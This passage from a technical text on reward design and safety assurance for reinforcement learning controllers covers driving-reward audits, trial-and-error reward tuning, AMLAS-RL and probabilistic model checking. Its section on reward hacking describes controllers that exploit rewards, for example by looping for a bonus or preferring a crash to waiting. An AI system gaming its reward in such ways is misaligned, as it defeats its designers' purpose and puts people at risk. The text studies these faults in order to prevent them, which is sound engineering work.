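Later work shows that the details of the scores matter too. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey et al., 2023) made the reward stricter about small errors and gave the controller a signal of accumulated error, so that it could correct a lasting bias in the current. Together with other changes to training, this made the shape up to 65 per cent more accurate in simulation and cut the time to learn a new task to a third or less, so the improvement is not due to the reward alone.

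### A spacecraft with one mission

GRACE-FO is a pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity field. Air drag lowers their orbit and degrades the data, and they have little fuel for climbing back. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) uses an MDP to decide when to climb and by how much. The planning period runs from May 2018 to December 2029, a year after a replacement is due to launch, so the task ends on a fixed date.

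The state consists of the altitude, in 1,500 bands between 300 and 500 km, the fuel, in 500 levels, and the time since the last manoeuvre. The controller can act once a month. Each month's reward rises with altitude, and falls if the satellites enter a resonant orbit, in which they keep passing over the same ground. Good data accumulate, but no amount of data makes up for losing the spacecraft. Rommel and colleagues therefore

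maximise E[ total reward ] subject to P(no safety violation) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. The spacecraft must never drop below 300 km, and it must not manoeuvre more than once every three months. The second requirement is the reason for keeping the time since the last manoeuvre in the state.

These choices agree with the table except for the mean, which may be a poor guide for a single mission. Solar activity changes the drag, and the thrusters do not always deliver the commanded thrust, so the fuel runs out early in 2025 in the worst scenario and lasts until 2029 in the best. A designer who wants a reliable minimum amount of data could maximise CVaR under the same safety limit.

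Rommel and colleagues first find the policy with the highest expected reward, ignoring the limit, and then calculate whether it is safe enough. If it is, it is also the best policy within the limit. If not, the designer needs another method. The delivery vehicle would fail this check because, without a penalty for scrapes, it always takes the short route, which breaks a limit of 0.005. The two steps never lead to the half-and-half mixture that meets this limit.

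The formulas in the paper have two weaknesses. The safety calculation uses the safest action at every step, so it gives the safety of the safest possible policy rather than of the policy the spacecraft will follow. The reward, as written, depends on all the resonant orbits encountered so far, but the state does not include that history.

Starting at 490 km with 5 kg of fuel, the spacecraft had almost no chance of dropping below 300 km and a 95 per cent chance of finishing above 425 km. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's scenarios, in which the final altitude ranged from below 300 km to 475 km and averaged 410 km. The scenarios do not weight outcomes by their probability, which may explain part of the difference. The policy can also be recomputed for a later starting point. With 1.5 kg of fuel left in February 2025, the recomputed policy still kept the spacecraft well above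 300 km.

### Published rewards for driving

Driving involves progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on other people. Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had turned these into rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The sample included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues on driving. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

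The states in these papers came from cameras, other sensors or lists of nearby vehicles, and the rewards were usually weighted sums. Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
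| Preference order | Does the reward agree with people about which of two drives is better? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | What crash rate would the reward accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage the bad behaviour that appears? | No blatant case, one subtle case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward omit an outcome that matters? | No count |
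| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune the reward to improve the learner's results? | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying in the middle of the lane. But this behaviour is not always good. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In the 8 closely studied papers that used shaping, none of the researchers separated the shaping rewards from the true ones or guaranteed that the shaping was harmless.

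For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both scores for 9 of the 10 rewards, since collisions were impossible in the tenth task. Seven of those nine scored the crash higher. In one of them, by their account, the car earned 1 for every metre of progress and lost 0.00002 for total collision damage, the same amount it earned for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Driving half a kilometre and crashing scored 501, while staying parked scored 0.

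The remaining two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured not driving at all. If p is the share of successful trips at that point, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, a parked car scores −120 because it runs out of time. A successful trip scores about −31 and a crash about −2,342, so p is 0.962. (The paper's appendix gives −516 for the crash because it omits the speed at impact, but the paper's value of p includes that speed.) The trips are 40 metres long, so the tolerated rate is one collision every 1.02 km. For the other reward, which is for crossing an intersection, the tolerated rate is one collision every 0.11 km.

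LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest of the nine, but a driver could still be acceptable under it while crashing at about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17.

A designer can run the same check on the delivery vehicle. At C = 1,000, waiting at the depot scores 0, a short trip without a scrape scores 16, and one with a scrape scores −984. The break-even value of p is 0.984, so taking the short route scores higher on average than making no delivery until about one trip in 62 ends in a scrape. An operator who finds that rate unacceptable needs a higher C or a limit on scrapes.

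The driving figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the seven rewards that favoured a crash was for a racing video game, where normal safety standards do not apply. Knox and colleagues scored the trips without discounting, although nearly all the researchers discounted rewards during training. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its full value. If the discount factor is part of the goal, as it is in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the cars were trained to maximise a different score from the one Knox and colleagues calculated. The results therefore show serious faults in the rewards as written, but they do not predict how often each trained car would crash.

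Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for the different objectives. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would make the exchange rates explicit, but it assumes that gains on one objective can compensate for losses on another. They also mention an alternative in which a trip succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision.

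### Later work on driving rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found similar problems. Most of the papers it reviewed simply added the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives safety no priority over progress. Weights can express priorities, but the right weights may change with the situation, and none of the papers adapted the reward to the driving context. Many papers penalised every collision equally, whether it was a light bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed. Ranking the objectives in strict order avoids weights, but it cannot treat two objectives as equally important, and the version reviewed needed a hand-tuned threshold for each objective. The only framework the review found for validating rewards was a set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

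The three reviewers then designed their own reward with other colleagues in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). The reward arranges the objectives in levels and gives each lower level a quarter of the weight of the one above. It also penalizes risk before any collision happens, based on the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles. They tested it at simulated intersections without traffic lights, on roads the car had not seen in training. The table compares the reward with and without the risk penalty.

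| Traffic density | Collisions, without and with | Leaving the road, without and with | Successful trips, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5%, 19.6% | 0.2%, 7.3% | 64.0%, 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9%, 30.5% | 0.1%, 8.9% | 45.5%, 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7%, 38.8% | 0.0%, 12.8% | 36.3%, 48.4% |

The paper reports 21 per cent fewer collisions on average, which matches an average fall of 21 percentage points in the table. The car also left the road more often, which offset some of the gain. At the highest density, the combined rate of both kinds of failure fell from 62.7 to 51.6 per cent, which is still far too high for a real car.

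The levels are also less strict than they look, because the reward is still a weighted sum. Abouelazm and colleagues removed the penalty for running out of time so that the car would not crash to avoid waiting. But with their published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 per step for driving below the desired speed, and the penalty for a crash at very low speed is about 25. Without discounting, a car that waited for more than 200 steps would lose more reward than one that crashed, so the reward could still fail Knox and colleagues' preference check.

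### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, such as crashing because a crash scores better than waiting. Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle adds a bonus of 3 for leaving the depot, to encourage it to set off, and the vehicle can turn back after one step. Driving out and back brings a penalty of 2 and the bonus of 3, so the vehicle can gain 1 with every loop without ever making a delivery.

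Researchers also call this specification gaming. DeepMind attributes it to a faulty description of the task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues agree, but object that both terms seem to imply the program is at fault when it has correctly optimised a bad reward. To test for a suspected loophole, they suggest scoring a run that contains the bad behaviour, then scoring the same run with as little changed as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

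*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that simplifying the true objective, even in ways that look natural, often leaves room for reward hacking. It concludes that a substitute reward must meet strict standards before it is safe to optimise.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions, probably because the designers had noticed them during testing and adjusted the reward. In one subtler case, a racing controller stayed in the middle of the track because its reward encouraged it to, and so did not take the fastest line.

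### What happens when experts tune rewards by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, studies the consequences of this kind of adjustment. In trial-and-error design, the designer trains a controller, watches what it does, changes the reward and tries again. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed for the paper, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

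The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The controller's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues first compared 5,196 such rewards by computer. They varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm, and always measured success by the number of steps without hunger. Some rewards that worked well in one setting worked badly in another, and the rankings in different settings were largely uncorrelated. They call this overfitting, because the reward suits one learning set-up instead of the task. Overfitting doesn't explain all of the effect, however, because lowering the discount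 factor from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the controller's objective as well as how it learns.

They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best controller they could. Of these, 68 per cent overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended, even in this simple grid.

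The experts typically judged each situation by itself, while the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being only hungry, and −1 whenever the controller is thirsty. Leaving the water to eat gains 0.1 per step for about 10 steps, until thirst returns, but every thirsty step on the way back loses 1.9 compared with staying by the water. If the walk back takes five steps, the controller collects more reward by staying by the water and remaining hungry, even though the designer's order looks sensible.

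### When iteration is sound

Practitioners have good reasons to revise a reward function repeatedly. The true measure of success is often a single reward at the end of a run, which a program may rarely reach by chance. With a realistic penalty for collisions, an untrained car can also learn not to drive at all, so it never gets the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but reject the usual remedy, a permanently low collision penalty. The true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how well the car currently drives. A designer can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

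They consider two kinds of trial and error appropriate. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, since these are part of the learning method. A designer may also change the true reward after seeing behaviour that reveals a mistake about the purpose, if the change only corrects that mistake.

Their ride service example shows how a designer can discover such a mistake. If the reward measures the proportion of the route completed, a service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second. A designer who sees the first behaviour in a simulation has learned that progress is a poor measure of a passenger's benefit, and should change the reward. If the car merely needs more training, changing the reward would hide the problem.

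Both kinds require a measure of success that stays fixed while the designer tunes the rest. For ACAS X, engineers can count simulated collisions and alerts under any set of costs, so they can tell whether a new set is an improvement. Booth and colleagues' results suggest also retesting the reward after any change to the algorithm, the discount factor or the length of training.

Iteration can correct only faults that show up in the tests. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for a robot that recognises several types of terrain but not lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless answer, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it. More tuning on the original terrain would never have revealed this fault.

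## What a safety case must show

Before the delivery vehicle enters service, its operator may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the main requirement is a scrape probability of at most 0.005 per trip. Arguing that the controller is optimal isn't enough, because with C = 500 and the expected total as the score, the optimal policy takes the short route on every trip and scrapes the machine twice as often as the limit allows.

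### Four claims behind "the controller is optimal"

An argument that a controller is safe because it is optimal depends on four claims, each of which needs different evidence. The table also lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of argument patterns for systems that include machine learning, has templates for defeaters too.

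| Claim | Supporting evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward claim: the combined reward function ranks policies as the safety requirements do | Scores of safe and unsafe policies; a proof that the penalty is large enough | An unsafe policy that outscores every safe one |
| Model claim: the states and probabilities match the real system | Operating records with confidence intervals; sensor tests | A missing variable or type of accident; changed conditions |
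| Solution claim: the computed policy is close to optimal | An exact solution, or a proven bound on the error | A learner that stopped early or never met a rare accident |
| Deployment claim: the installed controller acts as the computed policy does | Tests of the finished software and hardware; monitoring in service | Delays, rounding errors, faulty sensors, later updates |

The reward claim has to cover nearly optimal policies as well as the best one, because many programs only come close to the optimum. At C = 650, the optimal policy is always to take the long route, which scores 10 and meets the limit. Always taking the short route breaks the limit but scores 9.5, so a program that stops within 5 per cent of the best score could return that policy instead.

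A designer with a complete model can check the solution claim without knowing the optimal policy. For a discounted sum, the program puts its estimated values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and measures how much they change. If no state's value changes by more than δ, the policy that picks the best action according to these values scores at most

2γδ / (1 − γ)

below the optimum. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1,000, the discounted scores of the delivery vehicle's two routes differ by 0.91, so δ must be about 0.05 or less to guarantee the right choice between them. A learner without a model can only estimate these changes, and only in the states that it visits.

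Supporting the model claim takes many trips when accidents are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the long route's scrape probability is at most 0.005, the operator needs about 600 trips without a scrape. A limit of one in a million would take about three million trips. Even then, the records would not account for a machine that someone installs beside the long route next month.

To check the deployment claim, an inspector can compare a table of fourteen states with the installed software line by line. A neural network is harder to check because it may give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In its guidance, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for engineers and regulators, asks developers to consider differences in numerical precision between development and operational hardware.

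Doubts about the four claims can add up. If the designer is 95 per cent confident in each, the probability that all four are true may be as low as 80 per cent.

### A safety argument for a simulated vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present a method for building such arguments called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for components that learn from labelled examples. Their example, here called the York vehicle after their university, is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must drive to a goal. Eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie at random positions. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. It has three safety requirements:

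- It must reach the goal before its energy runs out with probability at least 0.6.
- It must spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- Its collision probability must not exceed 0.1. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but its checks use this meaning.

AMLAS-RL has six stages, and each produces part of the safety argument.

| Stage | Main work | York vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Set the safety requirements | The three requirements above |
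| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them for the learning component | No change, because the component controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plan the training, internal tests and independent verification | Random layouts, plus verification trials that start near the obstacle |
| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, then train and test the controller | An initial 500 training runs and 1,000 internal trials |
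| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the controller | Random trials, trials near the obstacle, and model checking |
| 6. Deployment | Test the complete system and record failures | Not reached |

The developers design the reward in stage 4, after the safety requirements and the verification plan are complete. They can't see the verification plan while designing the reward, so they can't tune it to pass the plan's tests. But the reward also influences which situations the vehicle explores, which affects the training data planned in stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work.

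The team partly considers the reward earlier, in stage 2, when it identifies requirements that conflict with the task. For the York vehicle, these are the limits on unsafe zones and collisions, because the quickest way to the goal may lead through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle.

### Why one discounted sum cannot state all three requirements

The York requirements are a reachability probability, a cumulative limit on a single run, and a failure probability. A sum of rewards can express either probability separately. For example, if the only reward is 1 at the goal, the expected undiscounted total equals the probability of reaching the goal.

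The difficulty comes from combining the rewards. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a collision carries a penalty of k, and the designer can choose among three policies that all respect the limit on unsafe zones.

| Policy | Reaches the goal in time | Collides | Meets both probability limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.50 | 0 | No | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.60 − 0.10k |
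| Fast | 0.85 | 0.12 | No | 0.85 − 0.12k |

The medium policy, the only acceptable one, outscores the fast policy only if the penalty k is above 12.5, and outscores the slow policy only if k is below 1. No value of k therefore gives the medium policy the highest score. Discounting does not help if all the missions end at the same timestep, because it reduces every score in the same proportion.

A fixed penalty per unsafe timestep does not capture the limit on unsafe zones. Two missions with 20 unsafe timesteps each have the same combined penalty as one mission with 40 and another with none, but only the first pair meets the requirement. For the reward to distinguish the two pairs, the state must include a count of unsafe timesteps.

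The reward for the York vehicle at each timestep is

β × (D before − D after) − cost

where D is the distance to the goal and β a scaling factor. The cost is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so one collision counts as much as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones. (The paper prints both costs as negative numbers, which would make collisions profitable, but this is presumably a misprint.)

Over a whole run, the progress terms add up to β times the difference between the starting and final distances, so without discounting, the total doesn't depend on how long the vehicle takes. A vehicle that stops just short of the goal and stays there until its energy runs out earns almost as much as one that arrives. The controller's 48 inputs are all readings from range sensors, and none of them measures the remaining energy. The reward claim is therefore weak for the energy requirement.

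### Verification results for the York vehicle

The table gives the results of the internal trials and the three checks by the verification team.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal trials (1,000) | Random trials (500) | Trials near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in each mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
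| Collides | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

When the vehicle started near the obstacle, it missed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to stage 3 and reconsider their plans, so the example ends without an approved controller.

The passes in the other columns are also uncertain. A success rate of 60.8 per cent in 500 trials has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 65 per cent, so the true rate could be below the required 60. The mean time in unsafe zones does not show that each mission stays within its limit. With a mean of 15.5 timesteps, up to 74 per cent of missions could spend 21 timesteps there if the rest spent none.

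In the random trials, 60.8 per cent of missions succeeded and 5.4 per cent ended in a collision, so the remaining 33.8 per cent must have run out of energy. Successful missions in the internal trials used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average. Many of the failed vehicles therefore probably got stuck, which is consistent with a reward that does not penalise waiting.

The trials near the obstacle also show that the requirements are ambiguous. The required success probability of 0.6 could be an average over all starting positions or a minimum for each one. If it is an average, the controller could still meet it despite a low success rate from difficult starting positions. The team should specify which is meant in stage 1, since the same test result could pass under one definition and fail under the other.

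### An argument for a controller that keeps learning

The York team verifies a policy that has finished learning. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) had earlier proposed a more general safety argument for systems that continue to learn in service. A traditional safety case predicts how a system will behave, so it stops being convincing if the behaviour changes.

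Their main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, given a definition of "acceptably safe", a description of the system and a description of its environment. Four claims support it:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards and costs, the change introduces no new hazard.
- If a safe change is impossible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
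- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The choice of reward and cost is critical because it drives every change in behaviour. According to Bragg and Habli, an overly protective choice may remove most of the benefit of learning, while an overly liberal one may greatly increase the risk.

Suppose an unlucky set of test trips leads the delivery vehicle to estimate the scrape probability at 0.004, and it then recomputes its policy with C = 1,000. The vehicle would switch to the short route and break the limit of 0.005, even though it had followed its reward correctly. To support the claim about safe changes, the operator would need an independent check before each new policy takes effect.

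The reward can also keep the controller from entering the fail-safe state. If stopping earns 0 and continuing has a positive expected total, a controller that maximises the expected total will continue. Bragg and Habli suggest monitoring for warning signs that the system is moving towards an unsafe state, so that it can respond before an accident. They also point out that switching to the fail-safe state can itself be dangerous. For instance, a self-driving car might have to keep control until it is moving slowly enough for a human driver to take over.

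They outline their argument but leave the supporting evidence to later work, and they do not explain how to choose a suitable reward. They also warn that too many restrictions on learning could prevent the system from discovering that an unfamiliar action is safer. Learning in a simulator reduces the danger, but then the designer has to show that the simulator resembles the real environment.

### Probabilistic model checking

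A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that a system satisfies a stated requirement. Once the designer fixes a policy, the MDP has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, a model with only states and transition probabilities. Let x(s) be the probability of ever having a scrape from state s. Then

x(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) × Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × x(s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. The value is 1 in a scrape state, which the designer has to add to the vehicle's original fourteen, and 0 at the destination if there was no scrape. At the depot, x is 0.01 for the short route, 0 for the long route and 0.005 for the half-and-half mixture.

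This calculation covers every run in the model, including rare ones that tests would probably miss. A designer can write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements such as "the probability of ever having a scrape is at most 0.005". The York team used PRISM, a program that checks such statements.

The checker can also calculate the highest scrape probability over all policies, which is 0.01 for the delivery vehicle. If the limit were 0.02, every policy would meet it and the safety case wouldn't need the reward claim. The lowest probability over all policies doesn't give this assurance. This was the weakness of Rommel and colleagues' safety calculation for the satellites.

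The results depend on the model. A neural network that reads 48 sensors is too complex to check directly in this way, so the York team built a simplified Markov chain from 5,000 trials. Its state contains the mission status, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The state leaves out the distance to the goal, so the chain merges situations in which the vehicle has very different chances of arriving. The state also has no count of unsafe timesteps, so the checker can calculate only their mean number. With a count up to 21, it could also calculate the probability of breaking the limit.

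Formal requirements can contain mistakes too. In the paper's formulas, the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided" are swapped, so the formulas as printed require a collision probability of at least 0.6. The published percentages suggest that the team ran the intended checks, but a safety case needs someone to check each formula against the requirement as stated in words.

### Checking the reward with the same tools

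A designer can use similar calculations to test the reward claim. The question is how high a policy can score while breaking the safety limit:

maximise J(π) subject to P(scrape) > 0.005

If the delivery vehicle takes the short route on a share p of its trips, its score at C = 1,000 is 10 − 4p. The vehicle breaks the limit when p is above 0.5, so every policy that breaks the limit scores below 8. The best policy scores 10, so any policy that scores within 2 of it meets the limit.

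| Penalty for a scrape | Best score | Upper limit on the score of a policy that breaks the safety limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 11 | None |
| 650 | 10 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The margin in the reward claim determines how accurate the solution must be. With a penalty of 650, the designer must prove that the computed policy is within 0.25 of the optimum, whereas a penalty of 2,000 allows a much rougher solution. However, a learner needs more trips to estimate the scores accurately when the penalty is larger, as the variance calculations for rare accidents showed.

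This check works best when the designer can solve the model exactly. For a large system, the designer can use a smaller model of the most dangerous situations, or a few chosen runs such as the parked car and the crash in Knox and colleagues' preference check. These checks can reveal a bad reward, but they cannot rule out an unsafe policy that scores higher.

### Learning within a verified plan

A developer can also verify a plan first and let the controller learn only within it. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues have an engineer and an application expert build an abstract MDP, a small model that merges similar states and replaces sequences of moves with single actions. A program generates policies for this model, and a model checker keeps those that meet the PCTL requirements. The users then choose one of these policies,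 and its choices become rules that restrict a learning program's actions in the detailed environment.

In the main test, a controller in a building had to reach an exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on the way. Security cameras covered some doorways, and detection ended the run.

| Method | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 4.01 |
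| Verified policy with the highest safety | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Verified policy in between | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| Verified policy with the highest reward | 0.78 | 4.50 |

Ordinary learning did not meet the safety requirement, while all three verified policies met both requirements. The last policy did better than ordinary learning on both measures, so greater safety did not require worse performance in this case. Ordinary learning had evidently not found the policy with the highest reward, and the rules may have made the search easier. The figures are averages over only five experiments.

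With this method, the reward no longer has to express the safety requirements. The guarantee instead depends on the abstract model including everything relevant to safety and describing it accurately. If the engineers overlooked a camera, the verified probability would be wrong. Mason and colleagues were working on a way for the learning program to report such errors so that they could correct the model and choose a new policy.

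### Computing a policy from the requirements

A program can also compute a policy directly from probabilistic requirements, without using a reward to describe safety. This could work for the York vehicle if its model were finite and its state included the remaining energy and a count of unsafe timesteps. Reaching the goal in time would then mean never colliding or running out of energy first, and all three requirements would become limits on the probability of entering a bad state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) notes that linear programming can already solve problems with several such limits.

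Their own method handles nested requirements, which contain one probability inside another. An example for the delivery vehicle is "With probability at least 0.99, the vehicle never enters a state from which its scrape probability exceeds 0.005." The long route meets both this requirement and the simple limit. The half-and-half mixture meets the simple limit, because its overall scrape probability is 0.005, but it fails the nested requirement because on half its trips the vehicle enters the short route, where the probability is 0.01.

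The policy with the lowest overall risk is not always best for a nested requirement. In one of Ohlmann and colleagues' examples, a policy avoids danger with probability 3/4 but has a 1/2 chance of entering a state where its chance of staying safe is too low. Another policy avoids danger with probability 2/3 but has a 1/3 chance of entering such a state. Before using a program to compute a policy, the designer has to decide whether avoiding danger overall matters more than avoiding those states.

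For each state, their algorithm calculates combinations of probabilities that some policy can guarantee. It repeatedly improves these combinations by working backwards from the next states. Every combination it finds is achievable, so any policy it returns meets the requirement in the model. If the requirement is achievable with room to spare on every probability limit, the algorithm will eventually find a policy. This second guarantee does not cover a requirement to stay safe with probability exactly 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

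The resulting policies may need memory and random choices, which makes them harder to inspect. Ohlmann and colleagues tested the method only on two small grids, where a robot had to cross slippery ground. In the first, the best policy for the nested requirement took a corridor with a higher average risk because the robot was less likely to enter a very dangerous position there. They could not compare the method with another because no existing algorithm handled these requirements.

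### Small policies that people can inspect

A computed policy is often a table with an action for every state, and it may have millions of rows. Engineers cannot easily review a table that large, and it may not fit on the controller's hardware. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns such a policy into a decision tree, which selects an action through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The designer sets ε, the largest performance loss the tree may cause. The program checks the finished tree with a model checker before returning it.

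In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south. A previous version of the program represented the optimal policy with a tree of 33 nodes. The new version used 21 nodes without any loss, and only 5 when it was allowed to lower the probability of success by up to 0.001. With the smallest tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. A reviewer can understand this plan at once and notice if it depends on a mistake in the model, such as a missing obstacle.

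The program makes trees smaller partly by ignoring states that the controller rarely reaches. But rare states may matter most for safety. Suppose the floor beside the machine is wet on one day in 1,000. At C = 500, ignoring the wet floor reduces the delivery vehicle's mean total by 0.0035 per trip. This is less than ε = 0.01, so the tree could leave out the floor and send the vehicle by the short route on a wet day, when the scrape probability is 0.019.

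A designer can limit this problem by measuring ε as a loss in safety instead of reward and setting it well below the permitted failure probability. If that probability is 0.001, an ε of 0.001 could use up all of it. Because ε bounds only the average loss from the starting state, even a small ε can allow a large risk in a rarely visited state, so the designer should check the most dangerous states separately.

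### What standards and guidance ask for

Imrie and colleagues report that functional safety standards have traditionally not addressed the features specific to machine learning. They cite a 2017 analysis that proposed changes to ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, to accommodate machine learning. The objectives written by the Safety Critical Systems Club's Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) are more specific, and include advice on reinforcement learning that is relevant to each of the four claims.

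| Claim | Objective | Advice for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Measure performance objectively | The reward should encourage the desired behaviour and leave no loopholes |
| Reward | Protect against typical errors | Reward hacking is a typical error |
| Model | Use suitable data | The training environment should respond to actions correctly |
| Model | Use a suitable algorithm | The definitions of states and actions matter |
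| Solution | Test with enough coverage | Count the state-action pairs tried, and repeat them if rewards are random |
| Deployment | Protect against changed conditions | Compare the rewards in operation with those in training |

The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes two faults in a reward. The environment may return the wrong number, for example because a simulator fails to register a collision, or it may return the intended number, but that number encourages the wrong behaviour. More accurate simulation can correct the first fault but not the second. To find loopholes that exist only in the simulator, the club suggests training in one simulated environment and testing in another, though it accepts that a second simulator may be expensive.

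The objectives for algorithms include justifying the settings of a learning algorithm, which would normally cover the discount factor, but they don't name the discount factor or the risk criterion. A developer could meet them by showing that γ = 0.99 makes learning stable, without considering that the discount factor also changes the goal. A safety case should therefore justify the discount factor and the risk criterion as part of the requirements.

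The club also treats the reward as part of the requirements but the states and actions as part of the implementation. If separate teams handle them, the reward may depend on something missing from the state. The York vehicle shows how this can happen, because the requirement depends on the vehicle's energy but the controller's inputs omit it.

The objectives are guidance, and developers can meet them in different ways. Users are expected to give evidence that they have met each objective or explain why it needs less attention in their system. According to the 2022 edition, the objectives had not yet been proven in practice. SASWG has since published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

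### Arguing from the reward or verifying the policy

To make a safety case, the designer can argue that the reward leads to safe policies, or verify the policy directly, whatever reward produced it. An argument from the reward requires all four claims, but it can cover policies that do not exist yet. If every nearly optimal policy is safe, the designer can retrain the controller and reuse most of the argument. The penalty theorems support this approach, but their assumptions often exclude random accidents or approximate learning. Proving that a neural network is close to optimal is also difficult.

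Direct verification doesn't need the reward claim or the solution claim. A policy can score badly and still be safe, and the verifier only has to show that the policy meets the requirements. Direct verification still needs the model and deployment claims, because a model checker or simulator may differ from the real system. The verifier must also repeat the work whenever the policy changes. For the delivery vehicle, that could mean another 600 trips without a scrape after every update.

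For a learned controller whose policy stays fixed, direct verification is usually the stronger approach because it tests the behaviour that matters and avoids two claims that are hard to prove. Imrie and colleagues also advise verifiers to look beyond the reward. A controller that learns continuously is harder to verify, since its policy may change before the checks are complete. The operator can delay each update until the new policy passes, or use a shield that checks the controller's actions before they are carried out.

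Evidence about the reward still helps verifiers decide what to test. The York vehicle's reward has no penalty for waiting, so the verifiers could look for layouts in which the vehicle gets stuck. The relative size of the penalties also suggests which risks the controller will take, such as crossing an unsafe zone to avoid the obstacle.

Direct verification covers only written requirements. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could meet all three requirements and still endanger its load, depending on how the load is carried. A reviewer may catch such behaviour before it happens by asking what else would earn a high reward.

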